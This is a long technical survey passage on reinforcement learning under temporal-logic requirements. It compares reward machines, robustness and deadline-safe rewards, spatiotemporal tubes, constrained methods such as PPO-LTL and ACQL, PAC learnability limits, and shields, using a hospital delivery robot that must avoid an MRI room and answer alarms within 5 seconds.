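Reward machines make rewards less sparse by also rewarding intermediate steps. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) tested one in a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. The baseline, plain PPO, earned a reward only when the door opened. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward over five training runs was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 without it. The 0.20 average would result if one baseline run learned the task and four earned nothing. On a 7 × 7 grid, both methods scored 0.97. The agent with the reward machine could also see which stage it had reached, so the extra reward may not explain the whole difference on the larger grid.

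Intermediate rewards can also trap the agent at an intermediate stage. In another test by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart had to balance a pole while visiting region A on the left and then staying in region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some policies settled near A and earned about 800 per episode. The remedy was an STL formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row:

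F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

### Robustness as the reward

Robustness gives partial credit, since a robot that ends 1 meter short of the exit scores higher than one that ends 4 meters short. But a robustness reward depends on the past. *Model-free PAC Time-Optimal Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) uses the formula "reach the target at some point up to now", whose robustness is minus the smallest distance to the target so far. If the target is now 3 meters away, the reward is −3 for a robot that has never been closer and −1 for a robot that once came within 1 meter. The same state therefore has two different rewards, which an MDP does not allow.

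For this formula, adding the previous reward to the state is enough, because the new best distance is either the old best or the current one. The alarm rule needs more memory. Tracking the oldest pending alarm is enough to decide whether the robot obeys, but the robustness also depends on how far the robot gets from the corridor within 5 seconds of each alarm. If alarms start at seconds 0 and 3, the agent needs one running maximum that ends at second 5 and another that ends at second 8.

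Before a deadline passes, the final robustness is unknown, so Gómez Ruiz and colleagues calculate an interval that must contain it. They recommend training only with short-horizon formulas, for which the interval soon becomes informative, and reserving long-horizon formulas for judging finished episodes.

A learner that maximizes *average* robustness can prefer a policy that often breaks the rule. Suppose the robot can leave the corridor by either of two doors. The near door always opens and gets the robot 0.3 meters clear of the corridor by the deadline. The far door gets it 2 meters clear, but it is locked 40% of the time, leaving the robot 1 meter short.

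| Policy | Runs that meet the deadline | Average robustness | Average with negative values counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Far door | 60% | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 | 1.2 |

The far door has the higher average robustness although it misses four deadlines in ten. Capping the reward at 0.3 meters would reverse the order, but the designer would have to know in advance what margin a safe policy can achieve. Bozkurt and colleagues reject average robustness as a training goal for this reason. They still report it as a result, counting negative values as 0, which favors the far door even more in this example. They also report the share of runs that satisfy the formula, which is more useful.

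### Reward machines for STL

The method of Bozkurt and colleagues rewards acceptance by an automaton and uses margins only to soften the boundary between success and failure. It translates an STL formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton, which splits into copies as new obligations arise, and all the copies must accept. After an alarm in the corridor, one copy tracks whether the robot leaves while the other checks for further alarms.

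The copies share a total weight of 1, and each split divides the parent's weight equally. At every step, the agent earns r times the weight in accepting states. If the robot misses a deadline, the waiting copy moves to a rejecting state, and the agent loses that copy's share of the reward for the rest of the run. To reward larger margins, the method treats each measurement as slightly noisy. In one example, a position 0.1 units inside a region counts as 60% inside and 40% outside, and the weight splits in the same proportion.

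Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return just below 1 is much less informative, because the copy that monitors for new alarms loses half its weight at each alarm. The first alarm determines half of the reward, the second a quarter and the tenth about 0.1%. A robot that answers nine alarms and always ignores the tenth would still have a return above 0.999.

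The experiments used five simulated environments: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, the formula concerned a single position x. The agent had to reach x > 3, then x < −3, without leaving the range from −6 to 6. The harder version added a deadline that required the agent to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of any visit to a target region.

The baselines used PPO with robustness as the reward. Three received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and the fourth had a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. Training lasted 400,000 steps, with five random seeds. Without the deadline, the reward machines soon satisfied the formula in every test run, and the baselines came close on only one of the arms. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version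 without the simulated noise satisfied it about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

The baselines differed in both reward and kind of memory, so the comparison does not show which difference made the deadline hard for them to meet. A baseline with observation history and the automaton's reward would have separated the two effects.

### Arriving on time or as soon as possible

Many reward functions favor early arrival by rewarding the agent for getting closer to a target. In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that early arrival is the wrong goal when the requirement is a deadline. They prove that if some policy always meets the deadline, the fastest policy does too, but many slower policies are equally acceptable.

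Their proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes vary, the policy that is fastest on average may not be the one most likely to meet a deadline. Suppose a route through a busy doorway takes 2 seconds in 80% of cases and 10 seconds in the rest, while a quieter route always takes 4.5 seconds. The busy route is faster on average, at 3.6 seconds, but it misses a 5-second deadline in 20% of cases.

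Liu and colleagues designed a reward function that gives the same total to every run that reaches the target by the deadline. At each step before arrival, the agent receives a reward equal to how much closer it moved to the target. When it first arrives, it receives 10. The reward function then subtracts the earlier rewards in equal parts over the remaining steps.

| Step | Robot that leaves at once | Robot that first waits two steps |
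|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 (arrives) | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 (arrives) |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

If the agent instead earned 10 for being at the target at step 5 and kept its rewards for approaching, the totals would be 13 and 12, with the faster robot scoring higher. The amount taken back depends on past rewards and the time left, so the state has to include both.

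The tests simulated a motor turning to a target angle and a rigid body, such as a satellite, turning to a target orientation. Each had to reach its target by a deadline while avoiding a set of unsafe states. The table gives the share of test runs that did both.

| System | Deadline | Deadline-safe reward | Robustness reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 15 steps | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
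| Motor | 20 steps | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| Motor | 30 steps | 100% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Rigid body | 15 steps | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Rigid body | 20 steps | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| Rigid body | 30 steps | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The new reward helps most when time is short. Some of its advantage may come from the larger state, since the agents trained with the other rewards apparently did not observe the time remaining. Some of the failures at 15 steps may be unavoidable because the starting point is too far from the target for any policy to arrive in time.

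### Spatiotemporal tubes

A designer can also work out in advance where the system should be at every moment. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a spatiotemporal tube, which is a region that moves and changes size over time. An existing algorithm builds the tube so that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with center c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is proportional to

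r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖

where x is the system's state. If the radius is 1 meter, a robot 0.4 meters from the center earns 0.6, and one 1.5 meters from the center earns −0.5. The agent needs to know only its state and the time, because the tube already accounts for the formula's past and future.

The formulas in the three case studies contain time windows. A wheeled robot had to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35, avoiding an obstacle on each leg. A cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds and keep it there while visiting one region from second 10 to 12 and another from second 18 to 20. A spacecraft had to reach either of two intermediate regions between seconds 7 and 8 and its goal between seconds 14 and 15. Building each tube took a minute or less, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The learned spacecraft controller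 stayed within the actuator limit, while an earlier formula-based controller for the same task exceeded it.

Jagabathula and colleagues show example trajectories but give no violation rate. The cart left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, exactly when it had to be in the first region. They present the cart's smooth return to the tube as an advantage over controllers that fail at the boundary, but acknowledge that leaving the tube could cause a collision in a safety-critical system.

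The reward permits these exits because it is a sum. For tubes with straight sides, it adds the margins from each dimension, so a cart that is 0.2 units outside its position limits and 0.3 units inside its angle limits still earns a positive reward if the two margins have equal weight. Time near the center can also make up for time outside.

A fixed tube, like a clock that starts with the run, is better suited to deadlines set by a timetable than to deadlines triggered by an alarm. To meet the deadline whenever an alarm might sound, the delivery robot would need a tube that takes it out of the corridor at least once in every 5-second window of the day.

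### Violations as costs

Constrained reinforcement learning can handle temporal rules by keeping the task reward and adding a cost for violations. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PPO-LTL, which runs one automaton per LTL rule. When an automaton detects a violation, it emits a cost whose size depends on the rule's weight. If a rule requires the agent to reach a goal, the cost continues until the agent reaches it. A Lagrangian method then adjusts a separate multiplier for each rule. PPO-LTL adds little computation, since training for 200,000 steps took 235 seconds instead of 226.

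The first test environment was Zones, where a simulated robot moves between colored areas under rules such as "avoid blue until you have reached green". Two versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO, but with only three random seeds these differences are well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain PPO ignores the temporal rules, which is plausible, but their results table has no column for violations of those rules. They give a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but no matching figure for PPO-LTL.

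The second environment was the driving simulator CARLA, with rules against collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings, among others. The table includes an ablation variant with a cost for collisions but no temporal rules.

| Method | Collision rate | Average number of collisions | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 | 103.0 | 7.7% |
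| PPO-LTL, strict cost limit | 0.143 | 154.3 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed cost limit | 0.170 | 10.0 | 23.6% |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.193 | 9.3 | 26.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the strict version's collision rate is 45% below plain PPO's, but its average number of collisions is almost 20 times as high. They define a violation rate as violations divided by steps, but plain PPO's 8 collisions in an average of 4,030 steps would give a rate of about 0.002, so the columns for collision rate and number of collisions can't both mean what their labels suggest.

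The last row also weakens the case for temporal rules in this test. Training with a cost for collisions alone led to about as many collisions as the relaxed version of PPO-LTL and a slightly longer drive, although the results varied greatly between seeds. None of these policies completed 30% of the route on average, so the experiment compares policies that drive poorly after a short training run of 100,000 steps.

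Like LTL, PPO-LTL has no durations. One of its example rules requires that entering an intersection eventually be followed by a green light, with no time limit. A deadline would need an automaton that counts steps, which the method could in principle use.

### Separating goals from safety conditions

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL) also keeps reward and safety apart, but it replaces the sum of costs with the worst moment in the future. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their program first finds the automaton's dead ends, which are states from which no accepting state is reachable. For each remaining state q, it reads off two things:

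- The safety condition S(q) is whatever must hold to avoid a transition into a dead end.
- The goals are the conditions that move the automaton forward.

For "avoid blue until you have reached green, then go to red", the safety condition is at first "not in blue" and the goal is green. Once the agent reaches green, the safety condition no longer applies and the goal becomes red.

The agent learns two estimates for every action. Q_r predicts the future reward for completing the task, and Q_c predicts the lowest value that the robustness of the safety condition will reach. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_c above 0. If c is the current safety margin, the training target for Q_c is

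γ_c · min(c, Q_c at the next step) + (1 − γ_c) · c

The factor γ_c rises toward 1 during training, so the estimate looks further and further ahead.

The worst value needs no tuned limit, unlike a sum of costs, because the agent mainly has to learn whether it is positive or negative. In tests with safety conditions, ACQL satisfied the formula in 75.4% of runs. The same algorithm with summed costs satisfied it in 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits.

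The constraint still contains an average, because Q_c is the *expected* worst value. If an action leads to a worst margin of +1 in 90% of runs and −1 in the other 10%, its Q_c is 0.8, and the constraint allows it. Average robustness has the same weakness. The weakness disappears when every action has a certain outcome, but it remains in a hospital where people step into the robot's way.

ACQL uses hindsight experience replay to deal with sparse rewards. After a failed attempt, the program treats the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so the agent still learns how to get there. Without this step, the success rate over 12 combinations of robot and task fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

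The main experiments compared ACQL with two earlier methods on three simulated robots. One baseline uses a reward machine and ends the run at a violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the whole formula in the tasks with a region to avoid.

| Task | Robot | ACQL | Logical Options | Reward machine |
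|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid a region | Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| | Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| | Four-legged "ant" | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | Point mass | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| | Quadcopter | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Four-legged "ant" | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop between two goals, always avoid a region | Point mass | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
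| | Quadcopter | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | Four-legged "ant" | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

ACQL's lead is very large, but it still failed in about 17% of these runs on average. A run can fail by entering the region or by not reaching a goal, so the violation rate may be lower. The 60% success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five seeds. That is consistent with three training runs that always succeeded and two that always failed, so a designer would have to test each trained policy separately.

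Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they then used it successfully on a real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the policy chose its actions from the state of the simulation. The 16 successes also don't rule out a considerable failure rate, since a policy that fails one time in ten would pass all 16 runs about 19% of the time.

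None of the tested formulas contains a deadline, but ACQL could use the countdown automaton for the alarm rule. The automaton can enter *violated* only from *1 left*, so the safety condition would be "clear" in *1 left* and empty in the other waiting states. Q_c would then propagate the risk of a violation back to earlier seconds. However, ACQL checks the condition against the robot's current position, so a robot still in the corridor when the automaton enters *1 left* would already count as unsafe, although it has one more second. The designer would have to add a waiting state or accept a deadline of 4 seconds.

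### Comparing the methods

The failure rates below come from different tasks and definitions, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Explicit deadlines | Failures after training | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machines for STL | Yes, counted from an event | None or few runs, with a 30-step deadline | Simulation |
| Deadline-safe rewards | Yes, one deadline counted from the start | 0–13.5% of runs for the motor, 2.8–37.3% for the rigid body | Simulation |
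| Spatiotemporal tubes | Yes, fixed time windows | No rate given, one visible exit from a tube | Simulation, possibly also a real wheeled robot |
| PPO-LTL | No | Wall-hit rate of 4.3–4.7% in Zones, collision rate of 0.14–0.17 in CARLA | Simulation |
| ACQL | No, but a countdown automaton could add them | 0–40% of runs in tasks with a region to avoid | Simulation, and one real robot arm |

The only clear hardware result is therefore for a task without a deadline. The three methods with explicit deadlines also avoid the hardest part of the alarm rule, which is that the robot cannot predict when the clock will start. Deadline-safe rewards and tubes start the clock at the beginning of the run. In the reward machine experiments, the agent starts the clock itself by entering a target region, so it can prepare its return before it goes in.

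The test closest to a real alarm is a highway simulation by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues. Its reward machine reacts when a car ahead has been too close for 10 steps. Other drivers can cause this, and the agent then has limited time to end it. The agents improved during training, but the test measures general driving behavior and does not separately measure how often they respond in time.

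## What can be guaranteed after a finite amount of learning

The success rates in the previous section describe policies after training. A designer would also like to know in advance how many interactions the agent needs to satisfy a rule nearly as often as any policy could. For rules that apply forever, no number is enough unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Probably approximately correct

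A learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for any tolerances ε and δ the user chooses, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. For a temporal rule, a policy's value is the probability that a run satisfies the rule. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, training must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the rule is within one percentage point of the best possible. δ allows for unlucky training data, and ε for errors that remain in the policy.

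The algorithm must meet this standard in every environment, after a number of interactions N that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

A PAC guarantee compares the learned policy with the best one, which may be unsafe. If the best policy misses the alarm deadline in 7% of runs, a PAC algorithm with ε = 0.01 may return a policy that misses it in 8%.

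### Two environments that look the same

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee in an unknown environment if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether the formula holds. Such formulas are called finitary. An example is "clear now or at the next step", with H = 2.

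Their proof that other formulas have no guarantee uses two small environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to a good state h with a small probability p, the other leads to a bad state q with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays in g. It can never leave h or q. The environments differ only in which action leads to q.

Suppose the rule is "never enter q". An agent that always takes the good action obeys it with probability 1, while one that always takes the bad action will eventually reach q, however small p is, and so obeys it with probability 0. For any policy, the probabilities of obeying the rule in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below one half.

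Until the agent leaves g for the first time, its data look the same in both environments. Any policy the algorithm chooses from such data is wrong in at least one of them. The chance that N interactions reveal the difference is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is 9.5% when p is one in a million and N is 100,000. In at least one of the environments, the algorithm then has at most a 55% chance of returning a good policy (9.5% plus half of the remaining 90.5%). To fail with probability at most δ in both, it needs

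N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

interactions. The table gives this minimum for δ = 0.05, along with the risk that a robot runs if it takes the bad action once a second.

| p | Chance that 100,000 interactions reveal the difference | Minimum N | Risk of reaching q within an hour | Risk over an unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 2,300 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 230,000 | 3.5% | 100% |
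| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.3 million | 0.36% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 2.3 billion | 0.0004% | 100% |

However large the designer makes N, the amount of learning, a danger's probability p can be too small for the agent to find it in that time. This hardly matters if the agent runs for an hour, because a danger that rare is also unlikely to occur within the hour. If the agent runs forever, the danger is certain to occur eventually, so the agent has to find it.

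The same argument applies to every formula that is not finitary, because each has a repeating trace whose verdict can still change after any number of repetitions. For "never enter", the trace is an endless series of safe rounds, and a single entry makes it a violation. For "respond eventually", it is an endless wait, and a single response makes it a success. Yang and colleagues build a pair of environments in which the agent repeats such a trace until a transition of probability p occurs.

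They also tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm with values of p down to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

### The robot's two rules

Neither G ¬room nor G (alarm → F[0,5] clear) has a PAC guarantee over an unlimited future, since that would require a finitary formula, for which an observer can confirm both success and violation at a finite point. Both formulas are safety properties, so every violation shows up at some finite point. Success can't be confirmed this way, because a robot that has obeyed either rule for ten years can still break it the next day.

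The proof applies to the deadline even though each response takes at most 5 seconds to judge. "If an alarm starts now, be clear within 5 seconds" is finitary, but "always" extends it to an unlimited number of alarms. Suppose the corridor has two exits, and one has a door that jams once in a million uses. A robot that always uses that exit will almost certainly miss a deadline someday, but 100,000 practice alarms will probably not reveal which exit to avoid.

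Both rules gain a guarantee if the episode has a fixed length. In an episode of 3,600 seconds, the room rule is decided at the end, and the alarm rule at most 5 seconds later. "Respond eventually" also becomes finitary, but it then means "respond before the episode ends". *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that G F and F G mean the same thing on a finite trace. "Return to the charger again and again" (G F) and "eventually stay at the charger" (F G) both only require the robot to be there at the last step.

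### What a longer episode costs

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the worst-case rate for finite MDPs with episodes of H steps as

S · A · H³ / ε²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The rate omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful for comparisons but not for predicting a training time. Extending the episode from a minute to an hour multiplies it by 60³, or 216,000. Halving ε multiplies it by four.

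Short episodes take less data to learn, but small risks add up over many episodes. The hospital should therefore choose ε for the whole period it cares about, not for a single training episode.

The tolerance ε also lets a policy slightly exceed a limit on risk. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) contains a lower bound for learners that must respect such a limit exactly. In the worst case, with discounting, they need a number of samples at least proportional to

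S · A / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

where ρ is a margin by which some policy can meet the limit. Reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this bound 100 times higher.

### Knowing the smallest probability

The impossibility proof depends on p being arbitrarily small. Suppose the designer knows a number p_min such that every transition is either impossible or has at least that probability. If p_min is 0.001 and the robot has tried an action 4,603 times in some state without entering the MRI room, it can rule out with 99% confidence that the action leads there directly. If p_min is one in a million, it needs 4.6 million tries.

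This assumption makes guarantees possible for all of LTL, though they can require a lot of sampling. The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) needs the ε-recurrence time as an input, which is how long a run must be to show the system's long-term behavior. The number of samples grows only polynomially with this time. But the paper's upper bound on it, calculated from p_min, grows exponentially with the number of states. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is already about 600 billion steps. Many systems show their long-term behavior much sooner, but the designer would have to know this to use a smaller value.

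Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use p_min to learn which transitions exist, and then reduce the formula to reaching some states while avoiding others. Their guarantee limits the regret, which is the total shortfall of all the policies used so far:

R(K) = Σ (v* − vₖ)

Here v* is the best possible probability of satisfying the formula, and vₖ is the probability under the policy in episode k. After K episodes, the regret is at most roughly proportional to √K, so the bound on the average shortfall, v* − vₖ, halves when K quadruples, although individual policies can still be poor.

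Another option is to guess p_min. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, learn in stages and halve the guess, ε and δ at each one. If the true value is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. With probability 1, every policy after some finite stage is exactly optimal. This does not contradict the theorem, because that stage depends on the unknown probabilities and the user cannot tell when learning has reached it.

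Checking a finished policy faces the same obstacle as learning one. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. A certificate gives each state a number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the policy reaches the target. For a robot leaving the corridor, this could be the expected number of seconds until the robot is out. The paper proves that without p_min, no number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP is enough to find such a certificate or to check a proposed one.

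Given p_min, their method estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to calculate the expected times. The certificate is guaranteed to hold in the real system if Bη < 1, where B is the largest expected time and η is the total error in the estimates. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps to the target. The certificate held in all seven small systems tested, including three where Bη was above 1. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, but when it isn't met, confirming that the certificate holds requires knowing the true probabilities.

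For "respond eventually", knowing a typical response time also helps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a known bound L on the expected time to reach the target in runs that reach it. Stopping runs after 2(L + 1)/ε steps then changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. If the robot needs 4 seconds on average and ε is 0.01, episodes of 1,000 seconds are long enough. This doesn't help with "never enter", which is never completed at a particular moment.

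All these guarantees depend on the designer supplying a correct value for p_min. The designer can read p_min from a simulator's code, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator. Nobody can measure the probability of the rarest event that could send a robot through the wrong door in a real hospital.

### Discounted temporal logic

Discounting changes the rule instead of adding an assumption. In the logic that Alur and colleagues study, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and a trace receives a score between 0 and 1. For F_λ p, the score is λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n. For G_λ p, the score is 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if p always holds.

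Every formula in this logic provably has a PAC guarantee, because events after about log ε / log λ steps can change the score by at most ε. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. As with discounted costs, late violations barely count, so a robot that enters the MRI room at step 500 in every run still scores 0.993. λ would have to be about 0.99995 for violations to matter throughout a day of one-second steps.

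Discounting also gives nearly the same score to responses just before and just after the deadline. With λ = 0.99, leaving the corridor after 5 seconds scores 0.951 and leaving after 6 seconds scores 0.941, although only the first is on time. A designer can avoid this by keeping the countdown automaton and discounting only the outer operator, as in G_λ ¬late. Any late response is then a full violation, but a violation far into the run still has little effect on the score.

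When all the operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine can calculate the score, so standard learning methods apply. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, but a policy with finite memory can score as close to it as the designer likes.

### Computably continuous objectives

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a more general test. An objective assigns a score to every infinite trace. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For such an objective, an algorithm can cut runs off at H and use an existing PAC method for finite episodes. An objective is computable if a program can approximate the score to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of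 the trace. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can compute H.

"Never enter the room" fails the test if success scores 1 and failure scores 0, because two traces can agree for a billion steps and their scores can still differ by 1 if only one of them enters the room afterwards. Robustness, measured as the smallest distance from the room over an unlimited run, fails for the same reason. Discounted reward machines pass the test. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends PAC guarantees to discounted agents that must handle many tasks, each given as a finite automaton.

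The scheme from the previous section that gives a reward of r in each accepting state also passes the test for any fixed r. An algorithm can therefore guarantee a nearly optimal *return*. But the policy with the best return has the best chance of satisfying the formula only if r is chosen correctly, and the correct choice depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer faces the original problem again when choosing r. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so an objective that fails it may still have a guarantee.

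### Why learning is still useful

The theorem concerns the worst environment for a given N, and a real hospital may be much easier. An agent can learn an excellent policy there even if no one could guarantee it beforehand. Robots also have finite working lives, so a hospital loses little by requiring a property to hold during each shift instead of always.

A designer can also test the finished policy. If it completes 3,000 independent one-hour runs without a violation, the hospital can be 95% confident that the policy breaks the rule in less than about 0.1% of such runs. This calculation doesn't require p_min or the number of states, and it works for neural networks too. The test conditions must match those in use, including how often alarms sound and where the robot is when they do. The result does not cover longer runs.

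None of this prevents violations during learning, because the agent may learn that an action is bad only by taking it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that can ask a mentor instead. Its average regret and the share of steps at which it asks both tend to zero, even though some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. A hospital with a reliable map of which movements can lead a robot into the MRI room can also base a guarantee on that map, instead of relying on the robot to learn this by trial and error.

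## Enforcing requirements during training and use

A program with information about which movements can lead to a violation can check each action before the robot takes it and replace the dangerous ones. This can protect people starting with the first training episode, if the information is correct.

### States from which a violation is still avoidable

Blocking only the final step into the MRI room would be too late. A robot that drives at 2 meters per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs v²/2 = 2 meters to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If it is 1.5 meters from the door and heading toward it at that speed, it will enter the room whatever it does next.

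For a product MDP with finitely many states, let W be the largest set of states with two properties:

- No state in W is bad, meaning that the robot is outside the MRI room and has not missed a deadline.
- Every state in W has at least one action after which all possible next states are also in W.

W is the set of states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever its environment does. Computer scientists call it the winning region because they treat the problem as a game between the robot and its environment.

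A program can compute W backwards. It starts with all states that are not bad and removes every state that has no action guaranteed to keep the robot among the remaining states. It repeats this until a round removes nothing.

Suppose the corridor has seven cells in a row, with a ward next to cell 1 and the MRI room next to cell 7. Each second, the robot stays put or moves one cell, and an alarm can start at any time. With the countdown automaton for the 5-second deadline, there are 43 states that are not bad, one for the ward and six for each corridor cell (one per automaton state). The table shows the round in which the program removes each corridor state.

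| Automaton state | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | in W | in W | in W | in W | in W | in W | 6 |
| 5 left | in W | in W | in W | in W | in W | 5 | 5 |
| 4 left | in W | in W | in W | in W | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 left | in W | in W | in W | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 left | in W | in W | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 left | in W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

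With 1 second left, only a robot in cell 1 can get out in time, so the first round removes cells 2 to 7 in that row. A robot in cell 3 with 2 seconds left can at best reach cell 2 with 1 second left, a state the program has already removed. The sixth round removes cell 7 in *idle*, because an alarm could start just as the robot moves to cell 6. The seventh round removes nothing, and 22 states remain, including the ward.

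A robot that starts a run in cell 6 can still meet the requirement by moving to cell 5 at once. But a robot in cell 5 must not move to cell 6, since an alarm could start as it arrives. The calculation therefore produces a rule that the designer would otherwise have to add by hand: the robot must stay within 5 seconds of a permitted exit even when no alarm is sounding.

### Shields

A shield is a component that keeps the robot in W. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems. Their program computes the shield before training starts. The shield can then work in either of two places:

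- Before the agent decides, it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from.
- After the agent decides, it replaces the chosen action if that action is unsafe.

In cell 3 with 4 seconds left, the robot may stay put or move toward the ward. With 3 seconds left, it must move toward the ward. In most other states the shield allows several actions, so the robot can still learn which earn the most reward. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and at every stage of training.

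The designer must know which next states each action can lead to, but doesn't need to know how likely they are. A rough description is enough if it includes everything the real system can do. It can have finitely many states even when the real system has infinitely many, and it can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as which supplies a robot is carrying.

When a shield replaces an action, the learner should record the action the robot took, or it will credit the result to the wrong action. A policy trained behind a shield also has no experience of the blocked actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

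### Shields with clocks and delays

Real robots can act between whole seconds. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, build shields from timed automata, whose clocks measure continuous time. In one example, a light switch must stay on for 1 to 5 time units whenever someone turns it on.

When time is continuous, a shield that waits for an error can act too late. Suppose the delivery robot needs 3 seconds to reach the exit and has exactly 3 seconds left. It has made no error yet, but any further delay takes it out of W, and the shield cannot determine whether the robot is about to move. Bloem and colleagues therefore let the shield take over at such moments with a "last-chance" action. At other times, the shield copies the system's output until it detects an error. An extended version also guarantees that the shield returns control within a fixed time after an error.

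The shields were tested on a reinforcement learning agent that controls a platoon of cars, both during and after training. The designer has to supply the requirement as a timed automaton. The guarantee covers only what the automaton describes, so the automaton has to include physical limits such as braking distance.

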